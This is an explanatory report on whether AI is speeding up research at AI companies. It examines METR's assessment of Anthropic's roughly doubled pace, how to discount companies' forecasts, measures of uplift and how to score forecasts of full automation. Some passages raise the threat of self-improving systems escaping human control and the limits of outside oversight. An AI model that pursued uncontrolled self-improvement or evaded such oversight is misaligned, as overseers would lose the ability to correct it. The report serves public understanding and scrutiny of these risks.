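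Parekh (2026), in the newsletter post *AI*, relays a Wall Street Journal report that the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon was quitting the industry because he feared nobody would be able to control self-improving systems. Coxon thought people might already have lost control by the end of 2027. His warning is the hardest to explain as salesmanship because he gave up a job at one of the world's most valuable companies, though he may still own shares. He could be wrong despite his sincerity, and the many colleagues who stayed may disagree with him.

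### What Anthropic wrote in public and in private

In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) repeated the claim. METR later read a private version of the report, and Brinsa describes how the two versions differed. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low. It added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private figures for one of the company's main indicators. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative to the public than "less than two".

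In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company's conclusion that the catastrophic risk from its models was low as of July 15. But METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

This counts against the simplest version of the hype argument, because a company that wanted to look as close as possible to self-improving AI would have published the more dramatic wording. But the discrepancy is fairly small, since the best guess is under two in both versions. The public mainly missed how unsure the company was.

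Incentives may still explain the difference. A high figure appeals to investors, but in a risk report it raises questions about whether a company's safeguards are adequate. Anthropic might therefore have had reason to exaggerate to investors and understate in the risk report. But if incentives can explain both figures that are too high and figures that are too low, a reader cannot use them to tell in which direction a particular figure is wrong.

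Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the company's redactions to METR's separate assessment of its acceleration, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. If he is right, Anthropic had a commercial reason to hide its best evidence of acceleration, at a time when showing it might have impressed investors.

### Sceptics, academics and safety groups

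Some people without shares in AI companies also expect early dates, so an early forecast clearly does not require a financial interest. The AI Futures Project does not sell AI models, yet it expects AI to outperform the best human researchers during 2027, before Clark's deadline. Salvaggio quotes an even bolder forecast from November, when the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said AI that matches the best human AI researchers was only "a couple of months away". These forecasters rely partly on what the companies publish, so they are not fully independent.

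Some outsiders also underestimated the acceleration. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration at Anthropic, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. METR then estimated a speed-up of about two times, so the people with a financial interest were probably closer to the truth this time.

Their critics have interests as well. Some academics fear for their funding if they take self-improvement seriously, and writers with sceptical readers have a reason to please those readers. The Huxiu essay advises China to keep to its own pace, which is easier to defend if American warnings are exaggerated. Safety organisations raise money and attract attention partly by persuading people that the danger is close. Anthony Aguirre, who runs one of them, the Future of Life Institute, called autonomous self-improvement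 "probably the worst idea in the history of humanity", but accepted that the companies were getting closer to it. His agreement with the companies he opposes is not very surprising, because a near date strengthens both his case and theirs.

Evaluators can also have something to gain. Salvaggio describes METR as having close ties to the industry and says that Anthropic commissioned its assessment. METR also depends on companies for access to their data, which gives it a reason not to offend them. However, Brinsa notes that METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the threshold. Almost every source on this subject has something to gain, so it isn't practical to ignore all those that do.

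### How far to discount a forecast

The alternative is to ask how likely the speaker was to make the forecast in any case. Bayes' rule turns the answer into a discount:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the forecast if the event is coming ÷ chance of the forecast if it is not)

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, or odds of 1 to 4. An informed speaker with nothing to gain would forecast it 60% of the time if it were coming and 15% of the time if it were not. The forecast is four times as likely if automation is coming, so hearing it raises the reader's odds to 1 to 1, or 50%.

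Now suppose there is a probability m that the speaker would make the forecast regardless, and that the speaker otherwise behaves like the one with nothing to gain. The ratio becomes

(m + 0.6 × (1 − m)) / (m + 0.15 × (1 − m))

| Chance that the speaker would make the forecast regardless (m) | Ratio | Reader's new probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 4.00 | 50% |
| 25% | 1.93 | 33% |
| 50% | 1.39 | 26% |
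| 75% | 1.14 | 22% |
| 90% | 1.05 | 21% |
| 100% | 1.00 | 20% |

If there is a 50% chance that the speaker would have made the forecast anyway, the forecast raises the reader's probability by six points instead of thirty. But the probability never falls below 20%. A company's promotion of self-improving AI is a reason for more doubt only if the company would have been less likely to promote it if it were real.

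Silence is more informative than a forecast. If the speaker had the chance to make the forecast and declined, the reader's probability would fall to about 11%, for any m below 100%. At an m of 90%, hearing the forecast raises the probability by less than one point, while not hearing it lowers the probability by more than nine. Outsiders would therefore learn more if OpenAI admitted in 2028 that it had missed its target than if it announced that it had succeeded.

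Agreement among executives can also mislead. If m is 50% and three speakers with unrelated motives all make the forecast, the reader's probability rises to 40%. If one shared motive drives either all three or none, it rises to only 23%, which is less than the 26% after a single speaker's forecast. Three people each giving their own honest view would seldom all make the same forecast, so their agreement makes a shared motive more likely.

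Nobody can measure m, but a rough guess is better than treating every company statement alike. The guess should be high for OpenAI's announcement that it had met a goal it defined itself, lower for Amodei's call to slow down, which could have hurt the offering, and lowest for the warning from a researcher who was leaving the industry.

This discount applies to the fact that someone made a forecast, not to the evidence they give for it. A reader can check Clark's benchmark results and give them full weight, allowing for any he may have left out. His 60% then adds little, because he based it mostly on the same results. Pachocki's forecast relies on results that outsiders cannot see, so it could contain information available nowhere else. But readers have to take his word for it, so m matters much more. An evaluator with access to the internal data can reduce the need for that trust, as METR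 did when it compared the two versions of Anthropic's report.

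## Measuring acceleration inside AI companies

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on November 5, 2026, is the closest outsiders have come to measuring whether AI is speeding up research at a leading AI company. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI was probably the main reason. Other measures of AI's effect range from 1.8 times to more than 45 times, largely because they measure different things.

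### METR's access to Anthropic

Anthropic invited METR to examine its internal data while the company was preparing to sell shares, Chan and Huamani reported in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). METR relies on donations and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people worked on the assessment from August 12 to October 29. METR interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use.

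Anthropic could decline individual requests, and METR worked only from records and interviews. Brinsa notes that METR neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Anthropic could also redact non-public information from the published report. METR had the right to disclose where redactions affected its findings, and it wrote that Anthropic had removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative".

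### The estimate of a doubled pace

The main public evidence is a score called AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR compared how fast the scores rose after October 2025 with how fast they rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Recent pace compared with the earlier one |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
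| Other choices in the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |

The main analysis implies that Anthropic made almost as much progress in twelve months as it would have made in two years at the old pace. Its interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. Recent models have gained more than their scores suggest if the hardest tasks are further apart in difficulty than the analysis assumes, and less if they are closer together. Brinsa reports that other assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and that most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Most, but not all, of METR's team settled on "about twice".

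METR offered two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, making the later rise look steeper than it was, in which case 1.4 would be the better estimate. Alternatively, other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, so including those models could distort the comparison, which would favour 1.9.

Anthropic also had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025. If its pace then was 80% of normal, 1.9 times that pace is about 1.5 times normal. But the field as a whole was not slow in that period, since Epoch AI found that progress on its index sped up in early 2024.

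Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make it much harder to believe that there was a single jump when Claude Mythos appeared, with no change in pace before or after it. That view was reasonable for someone who looked only at released models. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. To place them on the same timeline as the released models, METR dated each unreleased model by when most employees could first use it.

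All of these figures measure progress on well-specified tasks, so Anthropic's models could be improving twice as fast at the work AI already does well and much more slowly at the work people still do.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

A company can also get better models just by spending more on training. In the spring, Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* named an unusually large training run and chance as the two most likely explanations for the jump with Claude Mythos, which cost about five times as much as earlier models.

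But training runs were already growing in the earlier period, so training compute could explain the faster progress only if it had started growing faster. Suppose better software and more training compute had each supplied half of the earlier progress. For compute alone to double the rate of progress, its contribution would have to triple, so a company that used to quadruple its training compute every year would now have to multiply it by 64. An increase that large would be obvious in the internal records METR had. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration.

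METR then had to judge how much of the acceleration came from AI rather than other factors, such as hiring. It thought that other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025, but that by October 2026 AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. The 80% figure is subjective, and METR's reasons for it are mostly redacted. In the interviews, one researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but with AI they tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on AI's share, and METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had "multiple plausible interpretations".

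Ruling out training compute also leaves the compute that researchers use for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become faster has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute for testing ideas. He estimates that this brings AI's share of the acceleration below 50%. He uses a formula from Greenblatt:

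software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If labour and research compute both triple, software progress becomes three times as fast, and labour accounts for 55% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. If that split applied to METR's 80%, AI's direct share would be about 44%.

The disagreement is partly about what counts as AI's contribution. If Anthropic bought the extra compute because AI had made its researchers faster, AI indirectly caused that part of the acceleration. The distinction still matters for a forecast, because AI can keep making researchers faster for as long as models improve, whereas a company can expand its experiments only as fast as it can obtain chips or divert them from other uses.

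### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Doubling the overall pace takes much more than doubling the speed of research, as Cotra (2026) explains step by step in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

1. Progress comes from better software and from more training compute. If software supplied between half and two-thirds of the old progress and compute growth has not changed, software has to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses 2 to 3 times, to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and AI's share of it.
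2. Better software comes from researchers' labour and from experiments. If the two matter equally and there is no extra compute for experiments, the gain in labour has to be the square of the gain in software, or 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the gain in labour has to be larger still. Cotra's guess is about 10 times.

She compares this to a researcher who lives through ten days for everyone else's one. That is more useful than nine extra colleagues, who would have to coordinate with each other. Her figure is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported in October, and she finds the match surprisingly good. But the match is weak support because both numbers are very uncertain.

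Tadepalli's argument would make the most difference at the second step. If compute for experiments grew by an extra two- to threefold along with labour, labour would need to grow only two- to threefold.

### Whether the loop now sustains itself

A company's software progress can average twice its old pace for a year without any feedback loop. Suppose research effort triples every year and software improves threefold a year. Suppose AI then suddenly makes every researcher four times as productive, but that gain never grows. In the growth equation with λ and β both equal to 1, software progress starts at four times the old pace, falls to twice the old pace after a little over four months, and is down to 1.3 times after a year. Over that year the software improves ninefold, which used to take two years.

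An evaluator who measured the first year would find that the pace had doubled and could rightly credit AI with all of the acceleration. But in the second year the average pace would be only about 1.2 times the original, because the easy ideas would be gone and AI would be no more helpful than before.

The unreleased models make a lasting change look more likely than a jump of this kind. If the pace holds, AI must be adding more and more to research effort, since ideas keep getting harder to find. Even that would not show that the loop sustains itself, because AI could be getting more helpful as companies train it with ever more compute, and the pace might fall if the supply of new chips stopped. Anthropic's staff and compute are still growing, so researchers have to rely on indirect tests such as Cunningham and colleagues' 15% threshold.

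Cotra points out that naively extrapolating compounding acceleration gives superintelligence within a year, and Mowshowitz, who also calls the extrapolation naive, says much the same about full recursive self-improvement. The extrapolation assumes that each increase in capability will continue to speed up research by at least as much as the last. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of particular bottlenecks, so outsiders can't judge how thoroughly METR looked or how close any bottleneck was.

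### Reactions to the assessment

Cotra called the report the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. She also thought it showed that Anthropic had crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration in its own safety policy. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with the speedup plausibly due to AI. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold.

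Cotra's reading is plausible, but METR's central estimate is almost exactly at the threshold. METR's baseline is also an average that may include a slow period for Anthropic, while the policy refers to the fastest sustained rate. If that rate was higher than METR's baseline, the company would have to speed up more to reach the threshold.

The top of Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research's forecast for the year, a speed-up of 1.3 times, falls just within METR's range. In the spring, Anthropic's staff reported being four times as productive, but Greenblatt put the true gain at about 1.6 times, according to Todd. He later helped Cotra with the modelling for her essay, which concluded that researchers may now be around ten times as fast.

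Mowshowitz was mainly surprised that so many people were surprised. Anthropic had already estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times in its documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, six weeks earlier. He changed his own views only slightly, and thought that anyone who changed theirs a lot should ask what they had previously got wrong.

Critics of the redactions accept that some details could help competitors. Brinsa objects to the delay the redactions create. If a model can help build its successor, outside oversight would be most useful between an advance inside the company and its disclosure. METR wrote that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal", and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. Mowshowitz would have preferred fewer redactions but thought the report was valuable enough to accept them. He supports the journalist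 Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena the company, which might let lawmakers see the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

Mowshowitz thinks METR is implying that its private case is stronger than its public one. He may be right, since METR bases its conclusions on more than the benchmark scores. But readers would probably still disagree if they could see all the evidence, because it has several plausible interpretations.

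### Counting code

The largest reported increases are in code output. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Output began to rise in 2025, when Claude could run code instead of only suggesting it, and rose faster in 2026, when models began to work alone for longer. According to the company's October securities filing, Claude was writing over 90% of the company's code contributions, and daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level.

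Anthropic says the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because it counts quantity and not quality. The later rise from 8 to 45 in one quarter is far larger than any change in how fast Anthropic's models improved, even if the two figures were calculated somewhat differently. AI may write longer code than a person would for the same job, or code for tools and experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. AI's share of the code is also close to its ceiling, so it will hardly move, whatever happens to research.

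Even a real gain in coding speed has a much smaller effect on research as a whole. Here is an invented project that takes 100 hours without AI:

| Step | Without AI | Coding 10 times as fast | All human work 10 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the experiment | 10 hours | 10 hours | 1 hour |
| Writing and debugging code | 40 hours | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| Waiting for the experiment to run | 30 hours | 30 hours | 30 hours |
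| Interpreting the results | 20 hours | 20 hours | 2 hours |
| Total | 100 hours | 64 hours | 37 hours |
| Speed-up of the project | None | 1.6 times | 2.7 times |

Making coding ten times as fast makes the project only 1.6 times as fast. Even if coding took no time at all, the project would still take 60 hours, a speed-up of 1.7 times, so the tenfold improvement already gives nearly all of the possible benefit from faster coding. Further gains have to come from the other steps. When AI speeds up everything that people do, waiting takes up 30 of the remaining 37 hours.

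The effect on overall AI progress is smaller still. If software supplies half of all progress and training compute the other half, making software research 1.6 times as fast makes overall progress about 1.3 times as fast.

The example treats the project as fixed, which makes the gain look too small. The researcher who told METR about skipped experiments did more than finish old projects sooner, because easier coding changed which projects were worth trying. A team can also work on one experiment while it waits for another, if it has enough chips for both. How much this adds depends on how good the extra experiments are, which a count of code cannot measure.

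### Counting the research that AI leads

The share of research that AI leads is closer to what a forecaster wants to know. Anthropic put this share at 26% for August 2026, based on ratings from its own models. In a forecast that Mowshowitz quotes, Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's data and predicted that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027, with nearly full automation plausible by the end of that year.

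The result depends on which curve is used to extrapolate. The share was about 1% in March and rose by about five percentage points a month through August. If it kept rising at that rate, it would reach 100% in November 2027. But new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, and on such a curve the ratio of AI-led work to the rest would grow by a constant factor each month. That ratio roughly doubled every month between March and August. If it kept doubling, Claude would lead 90% of the work by January 2027.

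Both curves are based on the assumption that the remaining work is no harder to hand over than the work Claude already leads. Companies presumably give AI the easiest tasks first, so handing over the last tasks could take much longer than either curve suggests. METR's tests of judgment are a specific reason to expect this slowdown.

A rising share also doesn't necessarily mean AI is replacing people. Suppose people continue to lead 100 projects, while AI adds 35 small ones that nobody would otherwise have started. If each project counts equally, AI now leads 26% of the research, although no human task has been automated. The share would be more informative if Anthropic weighted each project by its value, but that value is hard to judge until long after the project has finished. A company's own models also may not be good judges of how much they contributed.

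### Asking the staff

Anthropic has repeatedly asked employees how much faster AI makes them.

| Date | Model | Reported gain | Implied pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 times (median) | 1.5 times |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 4 times (geometric mean) | 2.1 times |
| October 2026 | Most capable internal model | 12 times (average) | 3.9 times |

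The last column applies Greenblatt's formula, assuming no extra compute for experiments. It shows why a 12-fold gain in personal productivity may only double the overall pace, especially since software is only one source of progress. Todd reports that Anthropic expected a fourfold gain in productivity to less than double the overall rate. He also calculated that Greenblatt's lower figure of 1.6 would speed up progress by a factor of only about 1.2.

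The reported gain grew sixfold in eight months, but the answers are not comparable. The October figure comes from informal polls on Slack, the workplace messaging service, in which employees voted with emoji. METR treated it as very loose evidence. People who use AI most are the most likely to answer such a poll.

METR had criticised Anthropic's more formal survey in May, in its review of the company's February risk report. It thought the survey provided little evidence about risk because the sample was small, the answer options were too coarse, and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted a missing response as a negative one. A single response can noticeably change the result of a small survey. In Anthropic's later survey about Claude Mythos Preview, which covered 18 people, each answer was worth more than five percentage points.

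In that later survey, one of the 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four others gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the tools around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the question further with them.

### Trials with and without AI

Experiments give another reason to distrust these answers. Using data from February to June 2025, METR found that AI tools made experienced open-source developers about 20% slower, although the developers thought the tools had sped them up. According to AI Engineer, Joel Becker, who worked on the trial, said this matters for forecasts because some researchers propose to estimate the acceleration of AI research simply by asking developers about it.

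One possible explanation is that the developers were still learning to use the tools, and that the time they spent learning would make them more productive later. Becker accepted this in principle but doubted that it explained the whole gap. An audience member suggested that people are particularly bad at remembering how long a task took, even when their sense of being more productive has some real basis.

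AI tools are far better now than they were in early 2025, so the 20% slowdown measured then is not a good estimate of their effect today. The finding that people misjudge their own speed may still hold. If so, Anthropic's staff are probably right to report gains now, but they could be badly wrong about the size.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, but AI had become so useful that the trial was hard to run. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, reported that many more developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. Those who refused are probably the ones who gain most from AI, so leaving them out makes the measured gain too small. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who volunteered. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once, which made it hard to tell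 how long each task took.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that avoided the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group matched the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

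The trial compares two AI models, so the gain over working without AI could be larger or smaller. If Opus 4.6 doubled people's speed on the task, as Anthropic's staff believed it did for their work in February, Fable 5 would make them about 3.6 times as fast as without AI. If Opus 4.6 made them only 20% faster, the figure would be about 2.2. Repeating the trial with each new model would show how quickly uplift is growing, even if its absolute level remained unknown.

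The task is also close to ideal for AI, because anyone can tell at once whether a script runs faster. The pilot counted only the hours that people actively worked. If most of a project's time is spent waiting for computers, halving the researcher's hours does not halve the time it takes to finish.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a measure that depends much less on opinion. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026) gives the company's record of pretraining loss on its own code. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts text it has not seen. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. A perplexity of four means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely continuations.

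In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Scaling laws, the formulas that relate loss to the size of a training run, would suggest a slowdown. For example, if every tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss by 10%, a loss of 1 falls to 0.9, then to 0.81, then to 0.73. Each step takes ten times as much compute as the one before and lowers the loss by a little less.

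By the same reasoning, larger training runs alone are unlikely to explain the acceleration. A company that used to multiply its compute by ten every year would have to multiply it by at least ten million a year to make the loss fall seven times as fast. Better training methods or better data are more plausible explanations, and AI may have helped to find them. But the record measures only how well the models predict code, so we can't use it to determine whether people or AI came up with the improvements.

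The choice of text could also affect the result. Models now write much of the code at AI companies, and code written by similar models may be unusually easy for a model to predict. If OpenAI's test included such code, part of the fall in loss would reflect a change in the text instead of a better model. A fixed set of older code written by people would avoid this problem, as long as none of it was in the training data.

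The factor of seven can't be compared with METR's factor of two for Anthropic either. Loss and AECI are different scales, and pretraining is only one stage of building a model, so loss could fall seven times as fast with a much smaller speed-up in the finished models. OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, as it has in mathematics. A further speed-up in the record would fit that forecast, but outsiders would still need to know how much of the work AI had done.

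## Scoring forecasts of self-improvement

Nobody can score a forecast of full automation yet, because it hasn't happened and the main deadlines are still ahead. Forecasters do have track records on related questions, such as benchmark scores and AI companies' revenue. Most of them underestimated these figures, but that doesn't show whose date for full automation is more reliable.

### Todd's review of 18 months of forecasts

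On October 24, 2026, Todd compared forecasts from the previous 18 months with what had happened. He included some he had made as a member of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's panel.

| Quantity and date | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
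| METR's 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | Most people: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help, end of 2025 | Most people: 4% | 5.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of the largest AI company, September 2026 | AI 2027: $38 billion | About $65 billion |

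Todd concluded that superforecasters and the public had underestimated AI the most, and that AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. If Altman's target of an AI researcher by March 2028 slipped in the same proportion, the AI researcher could arrive as late as the start of 2033. But this pattern comes from forecasts of a few months and may not hold for one of more than two years.

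The largest error was in mathematics. In December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous open questions. In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by December 2027. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that in summer 2026, top forecasters put the chance of a solution that year at only 5%.

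Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 he didn't know whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. He also misjudged what steady progress looks like on a benchmark. If scores grow exponentially, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%, but he had expected something closer to 10% to 12%.

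Todd published his review in October, but several of the forecasts were for the end of December, which biased the review toward finding forecasts too low. By October, a result could already show that one of these forecasts was too low, but not that it was too high. For example, Todd's own forecast of $225 billion in revenue for frontier companies by the end of 2026 looked too high, but he could not yet count it as a miss. He also chose which forecasts to review, and he mostly compared medians and ranges with the results instead of calculating a score.

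### Other track records

Some forecasters did well on the same benchmarks. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviews AI Digest's survey of 421 people, mostly its own followers. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were almost as close on RE-Bench, slightly too high on a test of fixing software bugs, and 20 points too low on a cybersecurity test. But they expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have $16 billion in combined revenue, and the total was $30.4 billion.

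These participants were unusually bullish, and half of them expected machines to beat people at every task by 2030. Even so, they underestimated revenue by almost half. One reason was that the survey gave them an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true figure was about $6.4 billion. This explains only a small part of the error, because even with the right figure, the two- to threefold annual growth that many of them expected would have given at most $19 billion.

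In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for a tournament on risks to humanity. By mid-2025 the answers to 38 questions were known, and the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, the superforecasters by more. According to the Longterm Wiki, superforecasters had given the AI advances that occurred an average probability of 9.7%, while experts had given them 24.6%. That comparison leaves out advances that did not occur, so someone who answered 90% to every question would have done better on it than either group.

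In a LessWrong review of predictions about 2025, jessicata reached the opposite conclusion, finding that most had overestimated AI. One person expected a score of 75% on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult academic test, but the best model got 37.2%. Another gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI model would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year, which was about nine months too early. jessicata notes that people who make striking predictions about the near future tend to be those who expect the most from AI. A collection of such predictions will therefore lean toward fast progress, whatever the field as a whole believes. Measuring the field's bias requires asking everyone the same questions.

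Another prediction in the review looked precise but was hard to judge. In March 2025 Amodei said AI would be writing 90% of the code within three to six months. jessicata marked this false, but readers disagreed about whether he meant lines of code or useful work, and Anthropic or the whole industry. By Anthropic's own count, the share of its code written by Claude passed 90% in 2026, so even on the narrowest reading his predicted date was up to a year too early.

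The AI Futures Project graded its own scenario, AI 2027, in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026). It estimated that measurable progress in 2025 had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and in July it raised this to about 75%. The 65% figure came from averaging the predictions within each category before averaging across categories. Averaging the individual predictions directly gave 75%, and their median was 84%, so the grade depended partly on how the predictions were combined. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the jump from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of happening within 2027.

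### From benchmarks to an event with no precedent

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To* (2012), Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala examined 257 predictions from earlier decades, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI. More than a third of those dates were 15 to 25 years after the prediction. Experts' dates were much like those of non-experts and those in predictions that had already failed.

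Armstrong and Sotala explained this with the psychologist James Shanteau's work on when experts are reliable. Experts tend to judge well if they see similar cases repeatedly, find out quickly whether they were right, and agree on what to look at. It also helps if they can break a problem into parts and analyse each one objectively. A weather forecaster, for example, predicts rain every day and knows by the next day whether the forecast was right.

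Forecasters of recursive self-improvement have no past cases to learn from, because no company has fully automated its research. Someone who makes a forecast in 2026 for the end of 2028 has to wait two years for feedback. Experts also disagree on what to look at, as their competing definitions show. But forecasters can now break the problem into parts and get feedback on some of them, such as benchmark scores, within months. This is an improvement on 2012, though getting better at forecasting benchmarks may not make them better at forecasting what follows.

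In the survey of 421 people, those who expected machines to beat people at everything by 2030 forecast 2025 about as accurately as those who expected it later. Epoch AI says this may be because people can agree about benchmarks but disagree about what high scores mean. Two forecasters could likewise predict every benchmark result correctly until 2028 and still disagree about the returns to research effort, so their records would not show which of them was right about an intelligence explosion.

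The mathematics forecasts are a closer comparison because they concerned something AI had never done. Experts were wrong by almost thirty years, which is a good reason to be less confident in late dates for automated research. But this is only one case, and a proof is easier to check than the quality of a research programme. AI also needed to solve the problem only once, whereas an acceleration has to last.

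### The Brier score

The Brier score is a standard way to score a probability:

Brier score = (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. For example, one forecaster might give a 60% chance of full automation by the end of 2028, as Clark did, while another gives 10%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
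|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.01 |

The score rewards people for saying what they believe. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% can expect an average score of 0.24 by saying so, but a worse 0.40 by exaggerating to 100%. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, which is a useful baseline. The 421 forecasters gave median chances of 60%, 30% and 65% that OpenAI would raise its official ratings of three risks from its models. It raised all three, so the medians scored an average of 0.26, slightly worse than always answering 50%.

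One outcome isn't enough to tell which forecaster is better. If the true chance of full automation by the end of 2028 is 60%, there is still a 40% chance that it won't happen. In that case, a forecaster who said 10% would score much better than one who said 60%, despite having been badly wrong about the odds.

Now suppose the same two people answer a series of unrelated questions, and one always says 60% while the other always says 10%:

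| Number of questions | Chance that the 10% forecaster scores better if every true chance is 60% | Chance that the 60% forecaster scores better if every true chance is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
| 10 | 5% | 1% |
| 20 | 0.6% | 0.04% |

Ten questions are usually enough to show which of these two forecasters is better, and twenty almost always are. It takes more questions to separate forecasters who are closer in skill.

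Questions about AI are usually related. Someone who expected the slower trend to return in 2025 would have forecast too low on FrontierMath, LiveCodeBench Pro and time horizons, all because of that one mistake. A good series should therefore include questions on which people disagree for different reasons, such as whether AI can replace researchers and whether ideas will run out.

### Turning a vague claim into three questions

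In jessicata's collection, the researcher known as Davidad predicted that by December 2026 "the RSI loop on algorithms will probably be closed", where RSI stands for recursive self-improvement. That date has arrived, but nobody can score the prediction because it includes no criteria for closing the loop and no designated judge. A forecast such as "self-improvement is near" is even harder to score because it also lacks a date.

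Researchers have already suggested things to measure. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 indicators, including how researchers spend their time and which actions AI may take without approval. Cunningham and colleagues list data that companies could publish, such as how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. Here are three questions that use these ideas:

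| | Can AI do research without people? | Does AI labour dominate the budget? | Has progress outrun its inputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | December 31, 2027 | December 31, 2028 | December 31, 2028 |
| Measure | Results of AI alone and of people working with AI on 40 new research tasks, each at least a working week long | Share of a leading company's research and development spending that goes to running AI researchers | Fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed capability score |
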